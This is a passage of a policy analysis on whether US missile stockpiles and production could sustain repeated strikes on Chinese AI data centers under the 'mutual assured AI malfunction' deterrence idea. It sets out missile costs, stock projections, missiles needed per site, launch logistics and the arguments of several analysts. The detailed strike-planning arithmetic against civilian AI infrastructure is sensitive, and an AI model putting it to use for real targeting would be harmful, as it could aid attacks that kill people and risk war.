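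The table also leaves out losses. If 70 percent of JASSMs arrive, each pound delivered costs about $3,700. LUCAS would still be cheaper if at least 24 percent of the drones arrived, or 37 percent at the higher price. For the guided bomb, the table omits the cost of lost aircraft. Without counting the crew, losing one $100 million fighter for every 40 bombs dropped would raise the bomb's cost to about $2,600 a pound, the same as a JASSM before losses.

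Warhead weight is also a poor guide to the damage a large building would suffer. In the middle case for an initial strike, 800 warheads of the 1,000-pound class have to reach China's AI sites. If the same number of 100-pound warheads were enough, an attacker could launch about 1,140 low-cost missiles for roughly $400 million, instead of spending $3 billion on JASSMs. If the attacker needed the same total warhead weight, it would have to launch about 11,400 low-cost missiles, more than the whole LCCM program, for about $4 billion.

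The answer seems to be somewhere in between. Iranian drones caused long shutdowns at Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, probably with warheads of about 100 pounds or less. But in a very large building, a small warhead might damage one hall and leave chips in the others usable.

Finally, cheaper weapons are useful only if they can reach their targets. A LUCAS launched from a ship 300 miles off the coast could fly at most 200 miles inland, and a Barracuda not much farther. Launching either from land would require a nearby ally's consent, which Japan, for one, might refuse. The cargo planes meant to carry some FAMM missiles would be very vulnerable near Chinese air defenses. The Air Force is pursuing a longer-range version of FAMM, but TWZ gives no range or delivery date for it.

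### Stealth bombers and hypersonic missiles

The most capable alternatives exist in very small numbers. The Air Force has fewer than 20 B-2 stealth bombers, each able to carry 16 bombs of 2,000 pounds. If ten were available, they could carry 160 bombs at a time, a fifth of the 800 warheads in the middle case. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 of the newer B-21, but most will arrive in the 2030s. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are also scarce. *US Air Force awards Lockheed Martin $694M hypersonic missile production contract* (Stassis, 2026) reports a late-September award for a missile called ARRW. At about $15 million each, the Congressional Budget Office's 2023 estimate, $694 million would buy fewer than 50. The Navy has ordered 50 of a cheaper type, Blackbeard, for about $90 million, with work due to finish in August 2028. Its maker, Castelion,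 is aiming for less than $500,000 each. The Pentagon wants authority to buy more than 12,000 over five years, but the missile still has to pass its tests.

### Would large numbers remove the constraint?

Supporters of low-cost weapons point to planned production rates. Building 10,000 LCCM missiles in three years would mean about 3,300 a year, nearly five times the recent combined annual output of Tomahawks and JASSMs. FAMM would add an average of about 5,600 a year. CSIS concluded in August that low-cost systems would arrive in large numbers before most of the expensive ones. It also found that weapons costing less than $600,000 would grow from about 49 percent of the precision munitions requested for fiscal 2027 to more than 70 percent in fiscal 2031.

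Military and political leaders have promoted the same approach. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, told senators that LUCAS had "flipped the cost curve" by making Iran use more expensive weapons. Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a "generational investment" in defense when he welcomed the May agreements (Senator Wicker's office, *Chairman Wicker Praises Agreements to Rapidly Expand Affordable, Mass-Produced Strike Weapons*).

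Skeptics doubt both the schedule and the weapons' ability to replace larger missiles. Novelly and Williams (2026) report in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* that experts do not expect the deals to fix the shortage immediately. Like the older manufacturers, the new companies have to expand their factories and find scarce parts. CSIS adds that the Pentagon does not yet know which of the cheap weapons work, and that commanders need to learn to trust them. Small Wars Journal welcomes the 10,000 missiles but warns against a strategy built around drones, which are less useful at long range. According to TWZ, the new missiles are meant to complement the expensive ones, not replace them.

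For AI sites, the skeptics have the better case through at least 2027. If every delivery came on time, an attacker in 2027 might have a few thousand low-cost missiles, most with little or no combat record. By 2030 there could be enough of them to matter, especially against sites near the coast. For sites far inland, the attacker would still depend mainly on Tomahawks, JASSM-ERs and a few stealth bombers.

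Cheap missiles may help more by taking over other missions. If they could sink ships in the Taiwan Strait or hit ports and airfields, the United States could keep fewer JASSMs in reserve for Taiwan. The Navy awarded CoAspire $70 million in July and Zone 5 $65 million in August to develop anti-ship versions of their missiles, and it expects the first to be in production by 2028. At the 5.6 percent hit rate assumed for subsonic missiles in CSIS's Taiwan wargame, 1,000 of these cheap missiles would score 56 hits, compared with 25 for the game's 450 LRASMs. But sinking a large transport ship might take several hits because the cheap missiles have such small warheads.

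## How many follow-up waves could stocks and production support?

If each site takes about 29 missiles, the United States could strike 40 Chinese AI sites in January 2027 and another 20 every year through 2031, while keeping 1,800 missiles, half its present long-range stock, for other wars. By the end of 2029 it would have only about 60 missiles above that reserve. If it had to strike 40 new sites a year instead, it would start using the reserve before the end of 2027. Large deliveries should ease the shortage from 2030, unless China is also opening sites faster by then.

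### What will arrive, and when

The calculation carries the stock forward one year at a time:

next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − missiles fired at AI sites − missiles used elsewhere

The result may not fall below the reserve. The starting figure is the 3,600 long-range missiles (2,100 Tomahawks and 1,500 JASSM-ERs) that the United States probably had left at the April ceasefire with Iran. About 360 more JASSM-ERs have probably arrived since then. But CSIS estimated in November that a third of the JASSMs were gone. If that estimate is exact, later fighting used up about as many as arrived, so 3,600 is still a reasonable guess for January 2027.

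| Year | Tomahawks delivered | JASSM-ERs delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 370 | 470 |
| 2028 | 100 | 370 | 470 |
| 2029 | 100 | 370 | 470 |
| 2030 | 650 | 700 | 1,350 |
| 2031 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

No public document gives these deliveries year by year, so the table combines several sources. CSIS expects the Tomahawk stock to recover in late 2030, with the Navy's order of 785 starting to arrive that March. Both can be true only if older orders supply roughly 100 a year until then. The 2031 figure assumes the Navy orders about 785 again in fiscal 2028.

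For JASSM-ER, the first three years use Ruhe and Cicurel's average of 370 missiles a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation* reports a similar number, 389, in the fiscal 2026 request, most of which should arrive in 2029. The later figures come from the Air Force's five-year plan. According to Defense Daily's *Air Force May More Than Triple JASSM/LRASM Buy Over FYDP*, the plan funds 3,967 JASSMs through fiscal 2031, or almost 800 a year, and the first should arrive in the spring of 2030.

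The last input is the number of missiles used in other operations. CSIS counts at least 175 Tomahawks and several dozen JASSMs used in smaller operations in roughly the two years before the Iran war. The calculation therefore assumes that other operations use 100 missiles a year, which excludes any second campaign on the scale of the first.

### The middle case, year by year

In the middle case for an initial strike, the United States fires about 1,140 missiles at 40 sites. If it does so in January 2027 and China then rebuilds or opens 20 sites a year, striking those would take another 570 missiles each year.

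| Year | Stock in January | Delivered | Used elsewhere (assumed) | Fired at AI sites (assumed) | Stock in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3,600 | 470 | 100 | 1,710 | 2,260 |
| 2028 | 2,260 | 470 | 100 | 570 | 2,060 |
| 2029 | 2,060 | 470 | 100 | 570 | 1,860 |
| 2030 | 1,860 | 1,350 | 100 | 570 | 2,540 |
| 2031 | 2,540 | 1,600 | 100 | 570 | 3,470 |

The stock would shrink by 200 missiles a year until 2030 and then recover almost to its starting level. The United States would fire nearly 4,000 missiles at AI sites over five years, more than it has in stock today.

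The recovery depends on money that Congress has not yet provided. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" to pass a reconciliation bill, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. That bill was supposed to pay for most of the new missiles. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, describes their bill to move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. It would provide $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts for nine munitions, including the Tomahawk, and $1.5 billion for additional LRASMs and JASSM-ERs. But the bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion, and Coons expects the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion, so some of this munitions money may be cut.

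If the larger orders arrived a year late, the stock would fall to 1,660 by the end of 2030, 140 below the reserve. Production limits could cause the same delay even with full funding. Experts told Breaking Defense that the requested purchases far exceed what manufacturers can build, and they expect the Pentagon to spread the money over several years.

Missiles could also arrive sooner. The Air Force has given notice that it intends to buy up to 11,200 JASSMs and LRASMs over five to seven years, with deliveries starting 27 months after it signs the contract, according to Naval News' *LRASM and JASSM Production to Triple Under New US Air Force Contract*. A contract signed early in 2027 would bring the first missiles in the spring of 2029, a year earlier than in CSIS's schedule. If Tomahawks also came a year early, the stock at the end of 2029 would be about 2,740 instead of 1,860. However,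 11,200 is the maximum, and it is more than twice the number that the Air Force's five-year plan would fund.

### Changing the assumptions

The earlier checks on buildings and warheads gave a range of 230 to 2,290 missiles for the initial strike, or about 6 to 57 per site across 40 sites. The next table shows how long a campaign could last across that range if none, half (1,800), or 90 percent (3,240) of the present stock is held in reserve.

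| Missiles per site | New sites struck each year | No reserve | Reserve of 1,800 | Reserve of 3,240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10, 20 or 40 | through 2031 | through 2031 | through 2031 |
| 29 | 10 | through 2031 | through 2031 | initial strike too large |
| 29 | 20 | through 2031 | through 2031, narrowly | initial strike too large |
| 29 | 40 | through 2031, narrowly | until 2027 | initial strike too large |
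| 57 | 10 | through 2031 | initial strike too large | initial strike too large |
| 57 | 20 | until 2028 | initial strike too large | initial strike too large |
| 57 | 40 | until 2027 | initial strike too large | initial strike too large |

The United States could strike again every year and still have nearly all the missiles it needs for a conflict over Taiwan if each site required six missiles. If each site required 57, it would have to use some of the half of its stockpile it meant to keep in order to finish the first strike.

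The choice of reserve matters almost as much. With nearly all the stock held back, an attacker has 360 missiles to fire, enough for about 12 sites at 29 each. This column is probably closest to the military's own thinking, because the best-known wargame of a Taiwan invasion used more long-range missiles than the United States now has. A president who believed that a Chinese AI project threatened the country's survival might still choose a smaller reserve. The "no reserve" case is hard to imagine, since the strikes could start the war that the reserve is for.

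A second war with Iran would change the results more than most of these choices. If it used another 2,100 missiles in 2027, the middle-case campaign would run out in 2028 even if none were held in reserve.

### The break-even point

An attacker can keep striking indefinitely if new missiles arrive at least as fast as it uses them. At 29 missiles per site, 700 new missiles a year would be enough for about 24 sites a year. But 700 is close to the most the two factories have recently delivered to all customers. The 470 a year that American forces can expect through 2029 would be enough for 16 sites, or 13 if other operations use 100 of those missiles each year.

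| New sites a year the attacker could match | 2027 to 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 6 missiles per site | 62 | 208 | 250 |
| At 29 missiles per site | 13 | 43 | 52 |
| At 57 missiles per site | 6 | 22 | 26 |

An attacker that strikes faster than these rates has to draw down its stock. The middle-case campaign does this until 2030, because it strikes 20 sites a year and deliveries cover only 13.

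Nobody outside China knows how many AI sites China would open each year under attack. If a country with 40 sites would otherwise increase its compute by a factor of 2.25 a year, it would add 50 sites in the first year, assuming new sites were the same size as old ones. An embargo that halved its supply of chips would cut that to 25. Newer chips do more work in the same space, so the number of buildings should grow more slowly than compute. Even so, 13 a year looks low for a government determined to rebuild.

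The number of new sites each year would probably not stay constant either. Suppose China opened 20 sites in 2027 and increased that number by half each year, opening about 100 in 2031. If each site required 29 missiles, the United States would fall below the reserve of 1,800 in 2028. If it kept no reserve, it would run out in 2031, even though annual deliveries would have more than tripled by then.

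The Pentagon could raise the break-even point for a while by taking the Tomahawks that allies have ordered. *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026) puts these orders at nearly 800 missiles. They would be enough to strike about 28 sites once each, but would become available only as fast as Raytheon built them.

### How dispersal moves it

Spreading chips over more sites does not necessarily force an attacker to use more missiles. Wrecking 130 buildings would take about 370 missiles whether China put them at 13 sites with ten buildings each or spread them over 65 sites, although the attacker would have to find the additional sites.

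The size of the buildings matters more. Suppose China divides the chips from one ten-building site among 20 buildings of half the size. If a smaller building needs only one warhead where the larger one needed two, the total stays at 29 missiles. If China divides the chips among 40 buildings, the total nearly doubles to 57, because each building still needs at least one warhead. The break-even point for 2027 to 2029 then falls from 13 sites' worth of chips a year to six. With every further division, the attacker needs more missiles to destroy the same number of chips.

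China could get a similar effect by leaving the attacker unsure which buildings hold chips. If half the buildings on the target list were empty or full of ordinary office servers, the attacker would need twice as many missiles for the same result. Three JASSMs cost nearly $8 million, which may be more than it costs to build a plain industrial shed. A convincing decoy would need more than a shed, though, because a working AI building uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

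### Could the missiles be launched?

The calculation so far assumes that the United States can fire any missile it has in stock. The number of missiles needed for follow-up waves would put little strain on its ships and bombers. Striking 20 sites a year takes about 48 missiles a month, whereas American forces fired an average of 54 Tomahawks and JASSMs a day at Iran for 39 days.

The initial strike would be much more demanding, because an attacker would want to fire most of the 1,140 missiles within a night or two. At the Iran war's average pace, firing them all would take three weeks, long enough for China to start moving its chips.

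The Navy could hardly do that alone. If the strike used 570 Tomahawks and 570 JASSMs, two converted missile submarines could fire 308 of the Tomahawks. About nine destroyers or cruisers could fire the other 262 if each carried 30, which is near the middle of CSIS's range.

Those ships would then be out of Tomahawks, and they cannot yet reload at sea. The nearest ports that American forces use are in Japan and Guam, within range of Chinese missiles. Hawaii is safer but about 4,500 nautical miles from Taiwan. At 20 knots, the round trip takes about 19 days, plus the time in port. The Navy could manage that if waves were a month or more apart and it rotated its ships. It could not fire a second large salvo in the first week unless it had kept loaded ships in reserve, and it would also want those ships to defend the fleet and Taiwan.

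Bombers can reload much faster. In the Taiwan wargame, a squadron of 12 carried about 200 missiles, so launching 570 JASSMs would take about 34 bombers flying once, or half as many flying twice. Thirty-four is a large share of a fleet of roughly 140, some of which is always under repair or assigned to nuclear missions. A monthly wave of 48 missiles would need only three bombers.

The Iran war does not prove that bombers could keep up a high rate against China. American aircraft fired about 28 JASSMs a day, fewer than two full bomber loads, and fighters launched some of them. B-52s flew from British bases that Iran did not put out of action. Against China, bombers would have to fly much farther and rely on vulnerable tankers. To hit sites deep inland, they would also have to enter defended airspace before firing. There is no public estimate of how many such missions the Air Force could fly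 in a month, or how many aircraft it would lose. Losses could halt a campaign before the missiles ran out, as they halted the American raids on Schweinfurt in 1943.

The missiles also have to be in the right part of the world. The Pentagon was still moving weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East in the summer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Missiles kept in the Middle East count toward the national stock, but a commander in the Pacific could not use them.

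### Finding the new sites

An attacker uses fewer missiles if it fails to find some of the rebuilt sites. If the United States found only half of the 20 sites that China opened each year, it would use 285 missiles a year instead of 570, and its stock would rise to about 2,700 by the end of 2029 instead of falling to 1,860. But the campaign would be going badly, because destroying only half of China's old and new compute would delay China by months rather than years.

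Missiles are therefore most likely to be the limit if China builds large sites that are easy to find and opens more than about 13 of them a year, and if the campaign takes place before 2030. If China disperses into small or hidden sites, intelligence may fail first. If it retaliates against American bases, the shortage of interceptors could ground the bombers while JASSMs are still in storage. Buying more cruise missiles would not solve either of these problems.

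### How much depends on unknown figures

The number of missiles needed per site has the largest effect. The public evidence fits both 6 and 57 missiles per site, and going from the lower figure to the higher one cuts the break-even point for the next three years from 62 new sites a year to 6. Most of this uncertainty comes from the number, size and layout of Chinese buildings and from how well China's air defenses work. A small part comes from the performance of American missiles, which the Pentagon can estimate from tests.

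The starting stock matters less, though public estimates of it vary widely. If the highest figure for prewar Tomahawks is right, the United States has about 1,400 more than the calculation assumes. With a reserve of 1,800, it could then strike 40 sites a year until 2029 instead of 2027. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*, which cited unnamed sources in August, implies a much smaller stock. Its claim is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding that two thirds of the Tomahawks and JASSMs remain. The claim would fit the Army's Precision Strike Missile better, since an Army official reportedly said that all of those were gone. If it were also true of Tomahawks and JASSMs, the United States could not carry out the middle-case initial strike in 2027.

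American officials can look up munition stocks and delivery schedules, and they presumably have a better count of China's current AI facilities than any outsider. But they would have to guess how many new ones China would open in 2029 if it were bombed in 2027. Chinese planners may not know that number themselves.

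## Is a strike that cannot be sustained still worth threatening?

Threatening a single strike might persuade China to make a limited concession, such as accepting inspections or promising not to automate AI research completely. It probably would not persuade China to give up advanced AI. One round of bombing would set China back by about a year at most, a much smaller loss than stopping for good, and Chinese planners can estimate from public sources how long the United States could keep bombing.

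### What supporters expect from the threat

Six months after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). By their fairly modest standard, MAIM has to hold back superintelligence only "for some years", until rivals can move to an arrangement they can verify. They also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a rival's project when it sees an imminent threat, so it does not need to survive an attack first or prove who made one.

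Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to America's preemption of Iran's nuclear program, but the comparison supports their case less than they suggest. Iran's enrichment plants stayed in ruins, but the attackers struck its missile plants again after eight months. A single strike on China's AI sites would cause a delay of five months to a little over a year, well short of "some years". A chip embargo or an agreement would have to provide the rest of the delay.

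Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreement is the likely outcome, even with a rival that is at first determined to race. Each act of sabotage shows the rival that the other side is serious, and the rival then has to protect its project with money it could have spent on research. If it refuses to talk, it reveals its intentions, and other states can justify stronger measures. They also doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect cheating and stop it.

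### When obeying costs more than defying

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that a state that halts its AI program under threat suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", so it might as well continue and hope it isn't attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

The objection is stronger when the attacker cannot strike again. Suppose the United States demands that China stop work on advanced AI for three years, and threatens a strike that would delay the work by one. Complying would set China back two years more than being struck. If China thinks there is only an even chance that the president will order the strike, the expected delay from defiance is six months. This leaves out the wrecked chips, the dead and the risk of war, which would make defiance worse for China. But China knows that a war would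 hurt the United States too.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors stopping the development of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success will leave it worse off. Abecassis thinks sabotage can slow an AI project but not guarantee its failure, and that a delay matters little to a state that expects to dominate the world, or to escape domination. A government relying on MAIM would therefore have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous.

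Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer. They would tie the threat to particularly risky steps rather than to all AI work, and above all to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. China could give that up and still keep its data centers and most of its AI business, whereas a strike might destroy 90 percent of its compute. A threat too weak to enforce a general halt might therefore be enough to deter an intelligence recursion.

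The narrower the demand, though, the harder it is to check, because automated research can run in the same buildings as ordinary commercial AI. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage doubts that anything visible from outside will reveal whether a computer is doing authorized work. Checking would therefore require inspections inside the buildings. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of attack to persuade states to allow inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections the threatening state does not know when to attack.

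### Can China count the missiles?

Mazarr has since argued, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Mazarr's claim goes too far when applied to the United States. By the middle estimate, an initial strike on 400 buildings would take about 1,140 missiles, and the United States probably has 3,600, though nobody knows how many would get past China's defenses. The claim is closer to the truth for the second and third years of a campaign, since new deliveries through 2029 would cover only about 13 sites a year.

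Chinese planners can make the same calculation, because the Pentagon publishes its missile purchases and most of its delivery dates. They also know how many of their own buildings hold AI chips and how many more they plan to open. Much of the uncertainty about an attack concerns those buildings, so Beijing may be able to judge the threat better than the government making it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a state that lacks confidence in its own attack cannot threaten one convincingly.

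China cannot know how many missiles a US president would hold back for a war over Taiwan. Depending on that number, the United States could strike all 40 sites in the middle case once, or only about 12 of them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity can deter. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the exact threshold, and no rival has tested it by taking down the US power grid.

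But nobody doubts that the United States has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. With cruise missiles, China could doubt both whether the United States would strike and whether it has enough missiles to keep striking. Firing them at data centers would also weaken the defense of Taiwan, and a Chinese leader who cared more about Taiwan than about a year of AI progress might accept the strikes for that reason.

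### Cheaper sabotage first

Supporters reply that missiles would be close to a last resort. The stockpile would therefore matter in fewer situations, but it would matter most when everything else had failed. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threats of ballistic attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

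An attacker can run out of cyberattacks too, because each one exposes the software flaw it exploited, and the victim can then fix it. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and this slowed both sides but did not stop them.

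Escalating step by step also gives the defender warning. If China used the time to divide its chips among four times as many small buildings, the initial strike would take about 2,290 missiles, more than the 1,800 available if half the stock is held in reserve. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, visible escalation because it shows resolve and leaves time for talks. But an attacker short of missiles has good reason to strike without warning, which rules out escalating visibly first.

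Dispersing data centers to protect them would set China back even if the United States never fired a missile. If dispersal slows training by 5 to 20 percent, and compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, China loses the equivalent of three weeks to three months of growth. The upper end is about two thirds of the delay from a single strike on existing data centers. But this setback happens only once, and the dispersed sites would be harder to inspect as well as to hit.

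An actual attack would probably push China further in the same direction. The delay model's author expects the victim to move its best project into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control, and to develop whatever capabilities seem useful against the attacker. An attacker that wanted more time to make AI safe might then find less cautious people building it. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself, and think an undeterred race would also be secretive and heavily protected. That seems fair, but a missile attack could bring about within weeks the secrecy that might otherwise have taken years to develop.

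### Early strikes and late ones

An early strike needs fewer missiles, but a president would have little proof of danger to justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect it and respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for that, and calls automated research about the latest possible red line. AI might also take over research gradually, with no single moment that clearly justifies an attack.

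Mazarr expects this kind of gradual, uneven progress. CNAS also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor observable, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is greater than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

Waiting for better evidence gives both sides time to build. The next table assumes that the United States fires nothing at AI sites before the year shown, keeps 1,800 missiles in reserve, and needs 29 for each site. Deliveries and other uses match those in the year-by-year campaign estimate, and both rates of Chinese growth are assumptions.

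| January | Missiles above the reserve | Needed if China adds 20 sites a year | Needed if the number of sites grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,800 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 2028 | 2,170 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 2029 | 2,540 | 2,290 | 2,570 |
| 2030 | 2,910 | 2,860 | 3,860 |
| 2031 | 4,160 | 3,430 | 5,790 |

If China adds 20 sites a year, the United States always has enough missiles for one complete strike, but the surplus for follow-up waves shrinks from 660 missiles in 2027 to about 50 in 2030. If the number of sites grows by half each year, the United States has too few missiles for a complete strike from 2029. It could skip some of the oldest sites, which would hold a small share of the compute by then, so its real position might be somewhat better.

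A president would also need stronger evidence to justify a strike that could not be repeated. Suppose the president expects an attack to start a war, and considers that war a quarter as bad as the AI disaster the attack is meant to prevent. If the attack were sure to prevent the disaster, it would be worth ordering once the president thought the disaster more than 25 percent likely. If a single strike had only an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. By the time the president had enough evidence to meet that threshold, there would be more sites to hit.

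Abecassis would avoid this problem by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Other countries can see both fairly easily, and an early strike would need fewer missiles. He concedes that the earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. China would also have to give up a great deal to comply, and a limited stock of missiles is weak backing for such a large demand.

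Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, would rather shorten the uncertain period. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate when nobody can tell how close a rival is, and that fast, open progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. That would give a president better evidence, but it would not reduce the number of sites.

### What a few months are worth

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. If that were still the gap, a strike that delayed China by five months would extend the American lead to 11 months, which might make little difference because the United States was already ahead. If China led by less than five months, the same strike would put the United States ahead. A short delay decides a race only when the race is that close and the attack does not also disrupt the attacker. A war near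 Taiwan, for example, could cut off many of the chips that American developers need.

A delay of months would matter most during an intelligence recursion, when a small lead in time could become a huge lead in ability. James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, doubts that even a huge lead would make the leader dominant. Submarines, decoys and hidden weapons would still let a nuclear-armed rival destroy some of the leader's cities, so the leader could not safely invade that rival or coerce it on vital matters. If he is right, there is less reason to take extreme measures to come first, and a few months' delay is worth less.

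Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this reasoning for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The product is about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments. By his definition, a strike that delayed American AI by only five months would not count as a success.

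A delay could also give researchers more time to make AI safe, but only if the attacker slows down too. If American companies kept racing, the strike would mainly change who developed advanced AI first. Delaney thinks a country frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on its rival's.

The remaining possibility is that a strike opens negotiations. The limit on repetition weakens the attacker most in this case, because its leverage comes from what it can still destroy. After the middle-case strike in 2027, the United States would have about 660 missiles above its reserve, enough to strike 23 more sites. China would know the approximate number and might prefer to hold out, as Yugoslavia did for 78 days in 1999.

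### What would an attacker with too few missiles do?

The United States might choose not to threaten a strike. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and rely on dispersal, backup capacity and good intelligence for their security. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country leads in AI. Either policy would leave every missile available for a war over Taiwan. But a resilient American AI industry offers limited protection if a Chinese developer loses control of a superintelligence, which is one of the two dangers that MAIM is meant to prevent.

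A government that believed it had only one chance might instead make the opening attack as large as possible. But destroying all of China's existing compute rather than 90 percent of it would delay China in reaching its planned total for the following year by only about two more weeks, because most of that compute has not been built yet. Destroying the last 10 percent would matter much more if a dangerous training run were already under way.

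A small attack could be worse than none, because the targeted government could give most of the surviving chips to its leading developer, which could then have more chips than before the attack. This weakens the case for striking only a few data centers, which would otherwise be the easiest kind of strike to present as restrained.

The third course is to escalate by other means. If the spare missiles were gone and China was still building, a president could stop, use the missiles reserved for Taiwan, or threaten something else. Beyond conventional missiles, Delaney's list of what a desperate state might do includes tactical nuclear weapons and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. Fearon's argument applies fully here, because China can answer nuclear threats with its own.

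There are also non-violent options. Brundage suggests making access to new chips, design tools and cloud computing depend on agreed safety standards, with the option of switching off hardware remotely if a country breaks them. These measures do not deplete munition stockpiles, but they work only as long as China wants foreign technology.

On balance, scarcity favors restraint when there is time to think, but in a crisis it could have the opposite effect. A president who feared that China was about to disperse its chips would have a reason to use the missiles at once, before dispersal made them far less useful. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and a small stockpile would make a hasty strike more likely.

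### A Chinese campaign against American sites

Even one strike would be harder for China than for the United States. The United States has about five times as much AI compute, so the method that gave 31 sites in China gives about 157 in the United States. Hitting them with 29 missiles each would take about 4,500 missiles, launched across an ocean by a military much less able to fight far from home. Delaney notes that Americans seemingly could not recognize a conventional strike as non-nuclear if it used the Chinese missiles with enough range, the DF-41 and DF-5B. China would therefore risk nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack.

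This makes the "mutual" in MAIM doubtful where missiles are concerned. Rehman and his RAND colleagues called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. But the United States, which is best able to carry out a missile strike, also leads in AI and so has the least need for one. China has more reason to sabotage its rival but would have to rely mainly on hackers and agents.
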